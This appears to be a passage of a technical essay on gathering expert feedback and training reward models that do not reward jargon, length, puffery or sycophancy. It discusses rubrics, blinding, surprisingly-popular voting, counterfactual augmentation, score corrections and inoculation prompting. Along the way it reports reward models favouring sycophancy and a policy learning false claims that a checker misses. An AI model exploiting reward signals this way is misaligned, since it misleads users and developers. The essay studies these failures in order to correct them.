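Swapping the labels changed people's choices by 13.7 percentage points and the AI judges' by 34.3. The label for the human text also named Queneau, so people may have been responding partly to his fame. The researchers repeated the experiment on AI judges with the plain labels "AI-authored" and "Human-authored" and found a similar bias. A developer who uses AI judges to extend a small set of expert opinions therefore has even more reason to hide where a text came from.

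The developer should remove names, institutions, prizes, journal titles and phrases such as "our earlier work". References can appear as bare numbers, which an expert can look up when she needs to check a claim. Hiding other experts' verdicts and keeping each person's answers confidential also helps, since people sometimes defend a norm they dislike when colleagues are watching.

Hiding the author's identity and record from experts loses little information when a model wrote the texts, because two answers from the same model don't have separate records. It loses more when a human author's record is evidence of care that a reader can't check. Blinding is also imperfect, because experts may guess an author from the topic or recognise a model's style, and it can't correct old reviews whose writers saw the names.

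Labels can also reflect a writer's status. Chakrabarty and colleagues wanted their reward model to recognise good human prose, so they added 180 published paragraphs to its training data. They scored every paragraph by an award-winning author 10 and every paragraph by a creative-writing student 7.5. The retrained model then gave high scores to other passages by prize-winning authors. It may well have learned something about good prose, but those labels were based on who wrote each paragraph rather than how good it was.

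### Separate scores for evidence, argument and presentation

An expert who answers only "Which is better?" can let elegant prose make up for weak evidence without anyone noticing. If she scores evidence, argument and presentation separately, the developer can see when this happens and decide how much each score should count.

Şahinuç and colleagues built reward models for scientific writing that judge one aspect at a time against written criteria. For a paper's discussion of earlier research, for example, one aspect is whether each citing sentence is consistent with what the cited paper says. Citing a famous paper doesn't help here unless the author describes it correctly. For peer reviews, the aspects include whether the paper's authors could act on the comments.

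Separate scores don't fully solve the problem, because an impression of one quality can affect judgements of another (a halo effect). Padding a review, for instance, made reviewers think it supported its criticisms better. Suppose inflated wording adds 1 point to an expert's score for presentation and 0.4 points to each of the scores for evidence and argument. If presentation counts for 20% of the total and the others for 40% each, the inflated text gains 0.52 points overall. Ignoring the presentation score removes only 0.2 points of that gain.

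A stronger remedy is to reduce each text to a list of its claims, numbers, conditions and hedges. One group of experts scores the evidence and argument from the list alone, and another scores the presentation of the full text. This takes more people, and the person making the list may leave out something important. A developer could use this method on a sample to find out how much the wording affects the scores for evidence.

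### Rubrics and the puffery in them

Writing a rubric before reading the answers can keep experts from choosing a favourite and then finding reasons for it. Haverals and Martin found that AI judges shifted their reasons in this way. They compared 5,846 pairs of explanations in which the same judge discussed the same two texts, first with the correct labels and then with the labels reversed. Judges who appealed to clarity both times switched to arguing for the other text in 9.0% of cases, compared with 30.1% for those who appealed to rule-following.

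AI judges can misjudge even rules that are easy to check. One exercise banned the letter "e", and GPT-4's version used it nine times. The AI judges chose that version 64% of the time when its label named a human author, compared with 29% when the label was correct. One judge praised it for leaving out the letter. A criterion such as "follows the rule" is therefore too loose, and the rubric should require the judge to count the forbidden letters.

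Training a model on expert rubrics can raise its score on such rubrics. *Autorubric* (2026) trained a small model on 321 requests, each with about seven yes-or-no criteria that experts had curated, and tested it on another 81. The model's average score on the test requests rose from 0.756 to 0.795, and the AI judge cost about $12. The researchers also used the test requests to choose the best of ten versions of the model, so the gain is probably slightly overstated. The score also doesn't measure whether experts would like the answers better.

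*RubricArmor* (2026) tested three models trained on AI-written rubrics on benchmarks that the rubrics did not come from. It reports that the models improved by doing the tasks properly rather than by writing longer or more heavily formatted answers. This suggests that padding did not drive the gains, but such a test doesn't detect jargon or inflated claims.

Since experts are expensive, developers would like language models to write the rubrics. *RubricRAG* (2026) found that, on health and research tasks, rubrics written by models without examples shared little wording with human ones, and an AI judge rated the two only moderately similar in meaning. *Rubrics as Rewards* warns that purely AI-written rubrics miss subtle criteria in high-stakes fields. In *Rubricon*, Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues (2026) did better by testing draft rubrics on sample answers and keeping the criteria that told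 the answers apart. Across five benchmarks, their scores matched those from expert rubrics 9% more closely than the best rival method's.

Matching the experts is a good goal only if their rubrics are good, and an expert can easily write a rubric that rewards the field's puffery. Most researchers would find the criteria on the left below reasonable, but the inflated report on school quizzes meets all of them.

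| Criterion | How the inflated report satisfies it | Safer criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Places the study in the literature | Mentions a laureate's programme | Names the closest earlier study and says what differs |
| Uses the field's terminology | Calls quizzes "assessment instances" | Uses a technical term only where a plainer one would lose meaning |
| Conveys the importance of the result | Claims "profound implications" | Gives the size of the effect |
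| Discusses limitations | Mentions a "rich avenue for future inquiry" | Says plainly what the study did not test |

The inflated report meets four of the criteria on the left, while the plain one meets only one, because it states that nobody checked whether the gain lasted. The plain report meets three of the criteria on the right, and the inflated one meets one. Neither compares the study with earlier work, a fault that experts would have missed if they had simply preferred plain prose.

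Automatic methods can have the same problem. *Many Voices, One Reward* (2026) has a language model write criteria in the role of a senior expert, and the model must consider, among other questions, "Would this survive peer review?" In a field whose reviewers like inflated prose, that question could lead the model to write criteria that reward it. The instructions also tell the model to value honesty about what an answer depends on, so the criteria could end up either rewarding inflated prose or discouraging it.

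*Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) instead derived a rubric from experts' grades on a small sample of rewritten search queries. This makes good use of scarce experts, but if the experts had graded inflated texts more generously, the rubric could have rewarded inflation too. A developer can check any rubric by using it to grade the counterfactual pairs from the audit, and should rewrite any criterion on which the inflated version scores higher.

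A rubric written in advance will also miss faults that nobody expected. Experts can revise it after reading some answers, as long as they then apply the revised rubric to different answers.

### Questions that test understanding

A reader who finds a text impressive may not have understood it. The developer can find out by asking a few questions before asking for a rating. For the quiz study, they might be:

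- How much higher did the quizzed pupils score?
- How many schools took part?
- Did the gain last after the term ended?

The last question has no answer in either report, and a reader of the inflated one may be less likely to realise this. Martínez and colleagues used similar questions to compare contracts, but using them to collect training data still needs testing. Answering questions might also make people less easily impressed by inflated writing. In Cruz and Lombrozo's experiments, jargon had less effect on people who had to write their own explanation.

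Discarding the ratings of everyone who answers a comprehension question wrongly would be a mistake, because wrong answers are the best evidence that a text is hard to understand. When most readers miss a question, the text or the question is probably at fault, but a reader who misses one that everyone else got right may not have been paying attention.

Writing good questions takes time, and a model trained on the results could learn to repeat the facts the questions are most likely to cover. The developer should vary the questions and record how long people take to read the text. Specialists should answer questions too, but only the intended readers can show whether the text suits them.

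### Edits in place of ratings

An expert who edits a text has to show which words she would change. If she replaces "quiz" with "assessment instance", the developer can see that the edit reflects the field's preference for inflated writing and leave it out of the training data.

Chakrabarty and colleagues tested a reward model trained on professional writers' edits to AI-written passages, with about eight edits per passage. The model chose the best of 20 AI-edited versions of each draft. Nine professional writers then ranked the chosen version, a randomly selected edited version and the original draft. The average ranks were 1.58, 2.09 and 2.26, where 1 is best. The writers also agreed with the model more often when its scores for two passages were further apart. An individual writer preferred the higher-scoring passage 55% of the time when the scores were within half a point on a scale from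 1 to 10, and 80% of the time when they were more than three points apart.

However, the model learned one group's standards, and its choices matched those of ordinary chatbot users only 51% of the time, no better than chance. Recognising AI writing may also explain part of its success, since a commercial AI detector with no training in quality scored 65% on the same benchmark. But the model had learned more than how to recognise AI writing, because it picked the passage the expert preferred 67% of the time when humans had written both, while the detector did slightly worse than chance.

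Editing shows how to remove a cliché or shorten a sentence, but a good editor may polish a paragraph without correcting its faulty argument. An edit can also change a claim, for instance by deleting "probably". For technical work, a specialist should check the edited version against the original.

How long an edit takes depends on the length and difficulty of the text. The passages in this study were 150 to 400 words long, whereas the editors who improved economics papers for Feld and colleagues spent about six hours on each. A developer could collect edits for a few hundred short passages, use them to find out what the experts object to, and write those objections into a rubric.

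### Asking what colleagues will prefer

Even with these precautions, most of the experts may still prefer the inflated version. *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) presents a voting rule for cases when the majority may be wrong. Each person answers a question and also predicts how others will answer. The rule selects the "surprisingly popular" answer, meaning the one that is more popular than people predicted.

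Their example is the question of whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people say yes because they know Philadelphia is a large, historic city, and they expect others to agree. Those who know that the capital is Harrisburg say no, but expect to be outnumbered. "No" therefore gets more votes than predicted, so the rule correctly selects it.

The rule might select a plainly written report even when most experts prefer an inflated version. Suppose 60% of experts prefer the inflated version but predict, on average, that 80% of their colleagues will. The plain version gets 40% of the votes, more than the 20% they predicted, so the rule selects it.

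To see why this could be right, suppose the experts know that 60% of them would choose the inflated version even if the plain one were better, and that 90% would choose the inflated version if it were better. An expert who isn't sure which is better will predict a vote between 60% and 90%. If only 60% then choose the inflated version, it has received less support than predicted and no more than it would get from habit, so the plain version is probably better.

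Prelec and colleagues tested the rule on 490 questions about state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and the prices of artworks. It made 21.3% fewer errors than majority voting. The art questions come closest to the problem of a shared bias. When a work was worth $100,000, an average art professional had a 30% chance of recognising that it cost more than $30,000, but a majority of the panel recognised this only 10% of the time. Most of the professionals had assumed that expensive works are rare, and majority voting counted that assumption once for each person who held it. The rule corrected for this by requiring only about a quarter of the votes to choose a high price.

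Prelec and colleagues say the rule can also handle panel decisions about scientific or artistic merit, but they tested it only on questions with answers that someone could look up. Using the rule to correct for style is only a proposal, and it could fail in several ways.

The rule depends on experts knowing about their field's bias. The eight academics Armstrong consulted all believed that clear writing helps a paper. If experts like these predicted that 45% of their colleagues would choose the inflated version, and 60% did, the rule would select that version.

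The rule can also overcorrect. If there is pluralistic ignorance, experts will overestimate how much their colleagues like puffery. Suppose the longer version of a report contains a condition that the plain one omits, and 75% of experts rightly prefer the longer version. If they predicted that 85% would, the rule would select the plain version even though it is worse. To detect this, the developer can include some pairs in which the plain version contains a deliberate error. If the rule still selects the plain version in those pairs, the experts' predictions are too pessimistic to use, but the developer could still test for pluralistic ignorance with their answers.

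Judges also need to know the subject. *Does the “surprisingly popular” method yield accurate crowdsourced predictions?* (Rutchick, Ross and colleagues, 2020) compared the method with majority voting for predicting sports results and elections.

| Predictions | Judges | Majority vote correct | Surprisingly popular rule correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| American football | All students | 53.9% | 51.4% |
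| American football | Top fifth on a knowledge test | 59.0% | 60.2% |
| US elections | Self-declared experts | 77.3% | 71.8% |
| US elections | High scorers on a knowledge test | 79.6% | 82.7% |

The differences are small, a few games or races in each case. The rule helped only when a test had shown that the judges knew the subject, and people who merely described themselves as extremely knowledgeable did worse with it.

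The extra question takes little time, but the rule needs many judges for each pair. If the true share preferring the inflated version is 60%, the result from 30 judges will typically be off by about 9 percentage points. The result from five judges will typically be off by about 22, more than the 20-point gap in the example. At $7.50 a judgement, 30 judges cost $225 per pair, so the rule is better suited to checking a sample than to labelling a whole training set.

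Ranking several answers would be even harder if everyone had to predict their colleagues' complete rankings. But Hosseini, Shah and colleagues (2021), in *Surprisingly Popular Voting Recovers Rankings, Surprisingly!*, found that a method using even a little information about predictions can beat conventional voting. A judge who cares about the outcome could also cheat by predicting low support for her favourite. Prelec and colleagues suggest paying people by a formula that rewards honest answers.

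### A conference that asks authors to explain themselves

Scientific communities can also change what they ask for. The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading conference in theoretical computer science, adopted new rules for its 2027 meeting because of AI. The programme committee writes in *Explaining the New Policies* that authors can now use AI to solve important open problems without understanding the problem or the field. Such authors couldn't answer basic questions after a talk.

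Each STOC submission therefore needs a 20 to 30 minute video of at least one author explaining the work. According to STOC's *Author Video Instructions*, the talk should cover why the problem matters, the ideas behind the proofs and the main difficulties. Authors may prepare their slides with AI, but a human author must give the talk. Reviewers don't judge production quality. They don't have to watch the video, but they may reject a paper solely because the talk is poor.

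The rules also discourage obscure writing. STOC's *Call for Papers* asks authors to write the first twelve pages for theorists in general, not only for specialists. The committee gives substantial weight to clear writing and may reject an unclear paper without a full review. A reviewer in a neighbouring area who can't follow the opening pages can therefore blame the paper rather than herself, which removes one reason for the guru effect.

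In return, the conference gave up double-blind review, in which authors and reviewers don't know one another's names. STOC had promised it in the *General Information* for the previous meeting. The new rules require authors to put their names on their submissions, partly so that they stand behind their work, so reviewers will see the status cues that a developer would want to hide. A talk may also favour confident speakers and people presenting in their first language, even though it shows more about what the author understands.

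Videos also take time to make and watch. In *The STOC Video*, Huiberts (2026) describes spending half a week on a polished video for an earlier meeting, though the new rules require much less. STOC lists 1,665 submissions for 2027, about twice as many as in each of the previous two years, despite a limit of five per author. Watching every video once, at 20 to 30 minutes each, would take 555 to 833 hours.

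The committee describes the rules as experiments, and it won't announce its decisions until February 2027. The organisers of FOCS, another leading theory conference, are also considering changes to their review process. *FOCS community survey* (Rabani, Canetti and Servedio, 2026) invites proposals until January.

Because STOC publishes all its submissions, a developer will be able to use its decisions to accept or reject papers as preference labels. But the reviewers will have seen the authors' names, and may have rejected some papers because of a talk that isn't public. A model trained only on the papers would then learn to penalize features of the text that didn't affect the decisions.

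## Training a reward model that does not magnify style

Reward models tend to exaggerate the preferences they learn. Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) note in *Patterning in Practice* that people chose the longer answer 56% to 63% of the time in public preference datasets. Yet reward models trained on such data strongly link length with a high score.

A reward model can magnify a style preference partly because experts' choices vary from pair to pair, while the model applies the same bonus every time. In ordinary training data, the version with jargon is preferred 54.4% of the time, which corresponds to a bonus of about 0.18. A reward model that learns this bonus exactly will score the version with jargon higher in every pair that is otherwise identical, so its skew rate is 100%. Real rewriting changes other things too, but even if those changes shift the difference in scores at random with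 a standard deviation of 0.2, the version with jargon still scores higher 82% of the time. When a developer keeps the best of 16 drafts, a bonus this small can determine which of several drafts of similar quality is kept.

Reward models can also magnify style because style is easier to detect than quality. Suppose lawyers choose the longer of two contracts 60% of the time, because the longer one more often has a clause covering a risk that the shorter one misses. A lawyer can check whether the clause is there. A reward model that can't understand the law can still match 60% of the labels by always choosing the longer contract.

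An average over all requests can hide a reward model's preference for inflated writing in some of them. Shapira and colleagues took questions in which the user states a false belief, and had a language model write 64 answers agreeing with the user and 64 correcting the mistake. For roughly 30% to 40% of the questions, public reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score. When the researchers selected the highest-scoring of several answers to these questions, agreement with the user rose as they drew more candidates, while it fell on the other questions. A reward model could likewise favour jargon in only one kind of document, so a developer should measure that preference separately for letters to clients and briefs to a court.

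### Comparing reward models with people

Bharadwaj and colleagues tested how reward models respond to five features of an answer:

- length
- structure, meaning lists instead of prose
- jargon
- sycophancy, or agreeing with the user
- vagueness, meaning many general statements instead of a few specific ones

For each feature, the researchers built counterfactual pairs from 100 questions. A language model answered each question, rewrote the answer to add the feature, then rewrote that version to remove it. The researchers compared the two rewrites and left out the original answer, because rewriting leaves traces of its own, such as smoother wording, and both rewrites have them.

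Four reward models, all trained on the same public collection of preferences, scored each pair. Three leading language models from early 2025 also judged the pairs. Three people judged each pair too, and the majority decided. For vagueness, the three people were the researchers themselves, because judging it took specialist knowledge.

The reward models preferred the longer version in 60.1% of pairs, while people preferred it in 33.7%. The reward models preferred the version with more jargon in 47.5% of pairs, and people did in 20.9%. The reward models chose the version with a list 89.5% of the time, and people chose it about as often. The AI judges preferred the sycophantic version in roughly 75% to 85% of pairs, compared with about 50% for people.

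The researchers also correlated each feature with the choices made by people and by a reward model. The average correlation across the five features was −0.12 for people and +0.36 for the reward model. People slightly avoided these features when little else differed, whereas the reward model clearly favoured them. The model could have learned some of this preference from its training data, in which people's choices slightly favoured jargon and more strongly favoured lists. When only one answer in that data was a list, people chose it 65.5% of the time.

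The result for jargon needs careful interpretation. The instructions for adding jargon asked for language suited to "a technically proficient audience", and those for removing it asked for words that a non-expert could easily understand. The judges were online workers, so it's no surprise that they chose the version written for non-experts four times out of five.

### The miscalibration rate and its limit

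Two judges can have the same skew rate and still disagree about every pair, so Bharadwaj and colleagues also calculated a miscalibration rate:

miscalibration rate = pairs in which the model's preference differs from the human majority's ÷ all pairs

On average, the reward models disagreed with people in 39.4% of pairs, and for jargon and vagueness they disagreed in more than 50%. If their choices about jargon had been unrelated to people's, they would have disagreed in about 49% of pairs, so they did no better than chance at predicting people's preferences about jargon.

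The rate treats the human majority as correct, which is a serious limitation when the humans are experts who share a bias. Suppose a panel prefers the inflated version in 60 of 100 pairs, and a specialist has checked that the jargon adds nothing in any of them. Three reward models would get these results:

| Reward model | Skew rate | Miscalibration rate |
|---|---|---|
| Copies all the panel's choices | 60% | 0% |
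| Always prefers the inflated version | 100% | 40% |
| Always prefers the plain version | 0% | 60% |

When calibration is measured against the expert panel, a reward model that copies the panel appears perfectly calibrated, and one that ignores useless jargon gets the worst result. A low miscalibration rate is therefore reassuring only if the panel's judgments are a good guide to the target.

For a sample of pairs, the developer can show the experts which feature differs and ask whether it was a good reason for their choice. The developer then uses the same formula to calculate the rate against both the experts' first judgements and these considered ones. A model that agrees with the first judgements but not the considered ones has learned the panel's bias along with its expertise.

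### Adding counterfactual pairs to the training data

Bharadwaj and colleagues tried to correct their reward models with counterfactual data augmentation, which adds artificial pairs that teach the model not to rely on a feature. For jargon, it works as follows:

1. A language model labels every answer in the original data for jargon.
2. The developer selects pairs in which neither answer has any.
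3. A language model adds jargon to the answer that people rejected.
4. The developer pairs this new version with the answer people had chosen, and labels the chosen answer as better.
5. The reward model trains further on the new pairs, mixed with some ordinary ones.

About a thousand examples per feature reduced average miscalibration from 39.4% to 32.5%, and the average gap between the models' skew rates and people's from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points. Miscalibration fell by 17 points for jargon and 23 for vagueness. These estimates are rough because there were only 100 pairs per feature, and the 95% confidence interval for jargon runs from 3 to 31 points. Scores on a general test of reward models hardly changed.

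Miscalibration rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for structure and from 40.6% to 44.4% for sycophancy. Both increases could be due to chance, but the researchers attribute them to over-correction. Before the training, the reward models' preference for lists was no stronger than people's, and their preference for sycophancy was weaker, so the training had no excess preference to remove.

The method has a weakness for expert feedback. In every new pair, the jargon is in the answer that was already worse. A reward model can get all these pairs right by learning that technical terms are bad, which is false in law or medicine. A developer can prevent this by including three kinds of pair:

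- the plain version of a text preferred to a needlessly technical version
- a precise term preferred to a looser phrase that loses part of the meaning
- a better answer in technical language preferred to a worse one in plain language

The training data should include some pairs in which the plainer version is better and others in which simplifying a technical term changes the claim. No rule based on vocabulary alone will fit both kinds, so the reward model has to learn when a term is needed. Specialists must write or check the second kind, because a language model instructed to simplify "matched" to "similar" may not detect that the claim has changed.

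AI judges can learn from artificial pairs too. In *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) had a language model write plausible but wrong answers that had one of twelve features, such as length, citations of authorities or a confident tone. They trained judges to rank the right answer above these, then measured how often a correct verdict became wrong when the worse answer gained the feature and, for most features, the better one lost it. For one judge that gives numerical scores, the rate was 33.3% after ordinary training and 12.2% after training with the new answers. For a judge that writes out its reasoning, the rates were 20.7% and 10.8%.

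On unaltered pairs, the scoring judge's accuracy dropped slightly, from 77.0% to 75.5%. On pairs where the worse answer displayed the feature, it rose from 56.9% to 80.5%. A judge that ignored the features should do about equally well on both, so the gap suggests that the judge now counts the feature against an answer. Alternatively, the altered pairs may have been easier, because for most kinds of alteration the researchers discarded pairs on which a stronger model no longer picked the right answer.

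### Adjusting the scores for length and style

A developer can also correct the reward model's scores without changing the model itself. The simplest correction is a length penalty. Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026) tested one in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* that subtracts 0.001 points per character, so 500 extra characters lower an answer's score by half a point.

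They also tested a more flexible method, which uses regression to estimate the usual score for an answer's length and subtracts it from the answer's actual score. For example, if a long answer scores 3.0 and answers of that length average 2.6, its corrected score is 0.4. If a short answer scores 2.1 and answers of its length average 1.5, its corrected score is 0.6, so it now ranks above the long one.

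The same idea extends to jargon, citations and promotional adjectives. The developer adds a term for each feature to the Bradley-Terry formula:

d = difference in content + w × difference in jargon

Training estimates w from the labels along with the model's other parameters, and the developer drops the jargon term when scoring new answers. However, an estimate from ordinary labels mixes the effect of jargon with the effect of whatever comes with it. The 54.4% from ordinary data gives a w of +0.18, whereas the 20.9% from the rewritten pairs gives −1.33. These estimates have opposite signs, though they aren't strictly comparable because the texts and judges were different. It is safer to take w from an audit with counterfactual pairs.

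Shapira and colleagues worked out the smallest penalty that stops training from making an unwanted behaviour more common than it was in the starting model. If a feature adds the same bonus to every answer, the penalty equals the bonus. They haven't tested this in training, and they warn that it requires a reliable detector for the behaviour, because a policy may learn to exploit the detector's mistakes. For example, a policy that loses points for the words on a jargon list could switch to jargon that isn't on the list.

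### Separate scores for style and content

In 2024, Lichang Chen and colleagues developed ODIN, a method intended to separate length from quality inside the reward model. A reward model usually has one head, the final component that turns its internal representation of a text into a score. ODIN trains two heads that together predict which answer people chose, while pushing one head's score to track length and the other's to be uncorrelated with it. The developer then discards the length head and trains the policy with the other.

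A developer could train one head of the reward model on experts' scores for evidence and argument, and another on their scores for presentation. This keeps the information about presentation, so the developer can decide how much it should count. But separate heads can't remove a halo effect from the labels. If inflated wording raised the experts' scores for evidence, the evidence head will learn to reward inflated wording too. Forcing a head to ignore length or jargon also removes credit for the substance that often comes with them.

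### Changing the reward model's internal signals

Developers can also try to find and suppress the internal signals that represent a feature, without collecting new labels. *One Bias After Another*, by Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), tests a simple version of this. Before a reward model produces a score, it represents the text as a long list of numbers. The researchers averaged these lists separately for verbose and concise answers, then subtracted one average from the other to get a direction associated with verbosity. They then removed the part of each text's list that lies along that direction. If a list had only two numbers, 3 and 4, and the first represented verbosity, it would become 0 and 4, and the score could depend only on the second number.

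A test of this method on length bias used school mathematics problems, each with a concise correct answer, a verbose correct answer and a wrong answer about as long as the concise one. An older reward model favoured verbose answers. Several newer ones had the opposite bias and sometimes preferred a short wrong answer to a long correct one. The newer models' developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for length and seem to have overcorrected. Removing the direction reduced both kinds of bias, and average accuracy on a general test fell only from 70.1% to 69.3%.

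The method also reduced the reward models' bias against hedging, which matters when the experts' field rewards overclaiming. That bias had lowered the models' accuracy by 22.6% on average when the correct answer began with an admission of uncertainty. A related test examined whether the models preferred high confidence when the answer was right. Removing the confidence directions at full strength raised the correlation between confidence and correctness from 0.18 to 0.39 in one reward model but cut it from 0.35 to 0.13 in another. The second model's preference for confidence had already matched correctness fairly well, so the correction removed useful information.

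The method didn't work for sycophancy. The five reward models favored a user's wrong answer 24% to 63% of the time, even on questions they could otherwise get right. Fein and colleagues could not reduce this without also reducing agreement with users who were right. They didn't test jargon, which may be more like sycophancy than length, because whether a technical term is good depends on the sentence and the reader.

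Two other teams suppressed smaller parts of the model. Shinoda and colleagues found the neurons whose activity best tracked five properties of the text, including length and bold text, and fixed those neurons at their typical values. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *SteerRM*, generated 500 pairs of answers with the same words, one formatted and one not. They used the pairs to find ten internal features that responded consistently to formatting, and switched them off. Jargon would be harder to isolate this way, because removing it changes the words.

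### When a correction goes too far

Several of these teams used RM-Bench, a test that makes over-correction easy to see. Each right and wrong answer comes in a short version, a detailed version and a detailed version with formatting. The wrong answer is more elaborate than the right one in the "hard" cases and less elaborate in the "easy" cases.

Wang and colleagues used it to test another remedy, changing how much each training pair counts. They estimated how giving each of 74,508 pairs more weight would affect the reward model's errors in the easy and hard cases. They then retrained the model with weights meant to improve the hard cases at the expense of the easy ones and reversed the labels of the 5% of pairs whose weights came out negative.

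| Remedy | Tested by | Change in hard cases | Change in easy cases | Change overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length penalty | Shinoda and colleagues | +9.7 | −6.0 | +1.7 |
| Regression on length | Shinoda and colleagues | +30.3 | −28.8 | about 0 |
| Fixing neurons | Shinoda and colleagues | −0.8 | +0.5 | −0.1 |
| Switching off formatting features | Sun and colleagues | +10.3 | −5.5 | +1.6 |
| Reweighting pairs | Wang and colleagues | +14.2 | −14.0 | −0.4 |

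The changes are in percentage points. The first three rows are for the same reward model. The fourth is the largest gain among the six reward models that Sun and colleagues tested. On average, the six gained 7.3 points in the hard cases.

Some loss in the easy cases is acceptable, because the uncorrected model got some of them right only by favouring the elaborate answer. A model that ignored style would do about equally well in the easy and hard cases. The reward model in the first three rows started at 88% in the easy cases and 50% in the hard ones, and got 76% right when both answers had the same style. After the regression, it got 60% of the easy cases and 80% of the hard ones right. The correction replaced a preference for elaborate answers with a preference for plain ones. Overall accuracy stayed at 71%, so a developer who checked only that figure would have missed the change.

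A reasonable average can hide a failure on one kind of request. In Wang's study, the reweighted model had almost the same accuracy in easy and hard cases for ordinary chat. But some test requests sounded dangerous and were actually safe, so the right response was a full answer and the wrong one was a refusal. When the right response was the more elaborate one, accuracy fell from 96% to 52%, so the model could hardly tell a thorough answer from a refusal. The researchers traced much of the drop to a small group of training pairs in which people had rejected a short refusal. A similar correction in law could teach a reward model to prefer a short contract that omits a necessary condition.

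Technical terms are at risk in the same way. Suppose a reward model adds 0.4 to a text's score for any technical term, needed or not, and a further 0.3 if the term makes the text more precise. If a developer subtracts 0.3 per term, needless jargon still gets a bonus of 0.1. Subtracting 0.5 gives needless jargon a penalty of 0.1 and a necessary term a bonus of 0.2. But subtracting 0.8 gives the necessary term a penalty of 0.1, so the reward model scores "similar" above "matched" even when the researchers did match the pupils. Only a penalty between 0.4 and 0.7 discourages needless jargon while still rewarding necessary terms, and the range is narrower for terms that add less precision.

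The developer needs test pairs in which the more technical or longer version is better, as well as pairs in which it's worse. A style correction is too strong or too crude if it makes the reward model more accurate on the second group but less accurate on the first. Specialists should write these pairs, and the developer should keep them out of training.

### Keeping a convention available on request

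A reward model's preference between plain and conventional writing should depend on the request, because penalising a field's conventions everywhere would make the policy useless to people who have to follow those conventions. A reward model scores an answer together with the request, so the same two texts can appear in the training data with opposite labels. The plain version is better when the request is to explain a study to parents, but the conventional version can be better when the request is for an abstract in the style of a particular journal, provided it makes the same claims.

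To build such data, the developer has to label the style of each text and the needs of each request. Bharadwaj and colleagues similarly had a language model record, for each pair, whether the question was technical and whether each answer contained jargon. A developer could add labels for the intended reader, the type of document and the amount of promotional language.

The labels can also go into the policy's training instructions. An application full of "groundbreaking" would come with the label "promotional language: high", and a plain one with "promotional language: low". The policy learns to write both kinds. After training, the developer sets the label to low unless the user asks for something else.

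*Inoculation prompting* is a related technique for training on texts that mix good and bad habits. The developer adds an instruction asking for the unwanted habit during training and removes it afterwards. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) trained a model on mathematics solutions that were all in Spanish and all in capital letters. With the added instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the model learned to use capitals but answered in English once the instruction was removed. They attribute this to the instruction already making Spanish likely, so that training does less to change the model's general behaviour.

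The technique also works when only some of the examples have the unwanted habit. Tan's team trained a model on an equal mix of Spanish and French answers, adding the instruction only to the Spanish ones. The model then answered in French by default. The instruction had the same effect as a style label.

A developer with an archive of successful grant applications could add the instruction "You write in the promotional style that funding panels expect" to help the policy learn how good applicants plan and justify a project without using their promotional adjectives by default. This is an extrapolation, since these experiments trained models to imitate texts and did not involve promotional language or a reward model.

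Another paper called *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), by Wichers and colleagues, reports that the more strongly an instruction brings out the unwanted behaviour before training, the better it suppresses that behaviour afterwards. A developer can therefore compare several instructions before training with any of them, by checking how much hype each produces in the starting model.

Adding the instruction to every example can backfire. In *Don't Inoculate Everything*, Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026) point out that the model then never sees the wanted habit on its own. That habit may come to depend on the instruction, and the unwanted habit may appear when nobody has asked for it. They tested six combinations of habits. In one, the model was supposed to learn technical terminology from answers that also gave harmful financial advice.

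Their solution needs a small set of clean examples, which show only the wanted habit. The researchers paired these, 5% of the data, with varied ordinary instructions and repeated the examples until they made up a quarter of the training. The other examples kept the special instruction. Compared with adding the special instruction to every example, this reduced the unwanted habit under ordinary instructions in all six cases and preserved more of the wanted habit on average.

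When some of the examples chosen as clean contained the unwanted habit, it spread to responses to ordinary requests, but treating a clean example as mixed did little harm. For the grant archive, specialists should therefore approve an application as plain only if they're sure, and leave doubtful ones under the special instruction.

The developer also has to check which requests bring the hype back. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) found that a suppressed behaviour returns most readily when a request puts the model in an internal state similar to its state during training. Similarity in wording predicted this less well. The study covered only two behaviours in one family of models, but it suggests testing many kinds of request, including ones that never mention style.

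### A grant application

Suppose the researchers who gave pupils weekly quizzes want money to find out whether the gain lasts. The funder requires sections on "significance" and "innovation". A model could draft the opening of the application in three ways.

> **Plain:** Weekly quizzes raised exam scores by 4 points out of 100 in six schools. We don't know whether the gain lasts, and we will test the same pupils again after two years.

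> **Conventional:** Significance: Weekly quizzes raised exam scores by 4 points out of 100 in six schools, but whether this gain endures is a critical open question. The proposed two-year follow-up will address it directly.

> **False:** Significance: Building on our demonstration of lasting gains in six schools, this transformative programme will establish weekly quizzes as the standard for effective teaching.

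The conventional draft uses the funder's heading and the word "critical", but makes the same claims as the plain draft. The false draft says the gain lasted, which nobody tested. The developer can have experts rank all three drafts under different requests.

| Request | Best | Second | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explain the project to parents | Plain | Conventional | False |
| Write the application for the panel | Conventional | Plain | False |
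| Make the application as persuasive as possible | Conventional | Plain | False |

The request determines how the first two drafts rank against each other, but the false draft always ranks last. With enough examples like these, the reward model can learn to favor the style a user asks for while still penalizing false claims.

Experts won't notice every false claim, so the developer also needs a check that compares each claim in a draft with the applicant's results and notes. Penalizing the false claims it finds may not be enough. Suppose one draft in ten contains a false claim before training. The claim adds 0.3 to the reward because it sounds impressive, and the check subtracts 0.8 if it finds the claim. With β at 0.1, ideal training divides the odds of a detected false claim by e^5, or about 148. If the check finds every false claim, about one draft in 1,300 will contain one after training.

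But suppose the check misses a fifth of the false claims. The missed claims keep their bonus of 0.3, so training multiplies their weight by e^3, or about 20, and the share of drafts with a false claim rises from 10% to about 31%. The policy has learned to make the kind of false claim that the check can't find. The developer therefore also has to remove the bonus, for instance by having experts score a project's significance from a list of verified claims instead of the finished prose.

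Inoculation prompting is suitable for the funder's conventions but not for false claims, because the model can still produce the inoculated habit when someone asks for it. Dymkiewicz and colleagues tried to reduce this by replacing up to half of the examples under the special instruction with clean ones, but the unwanted habit only became less common on request and did not disappear. If an application in the archive contains a false claim, the developer should correct it or leave it out.

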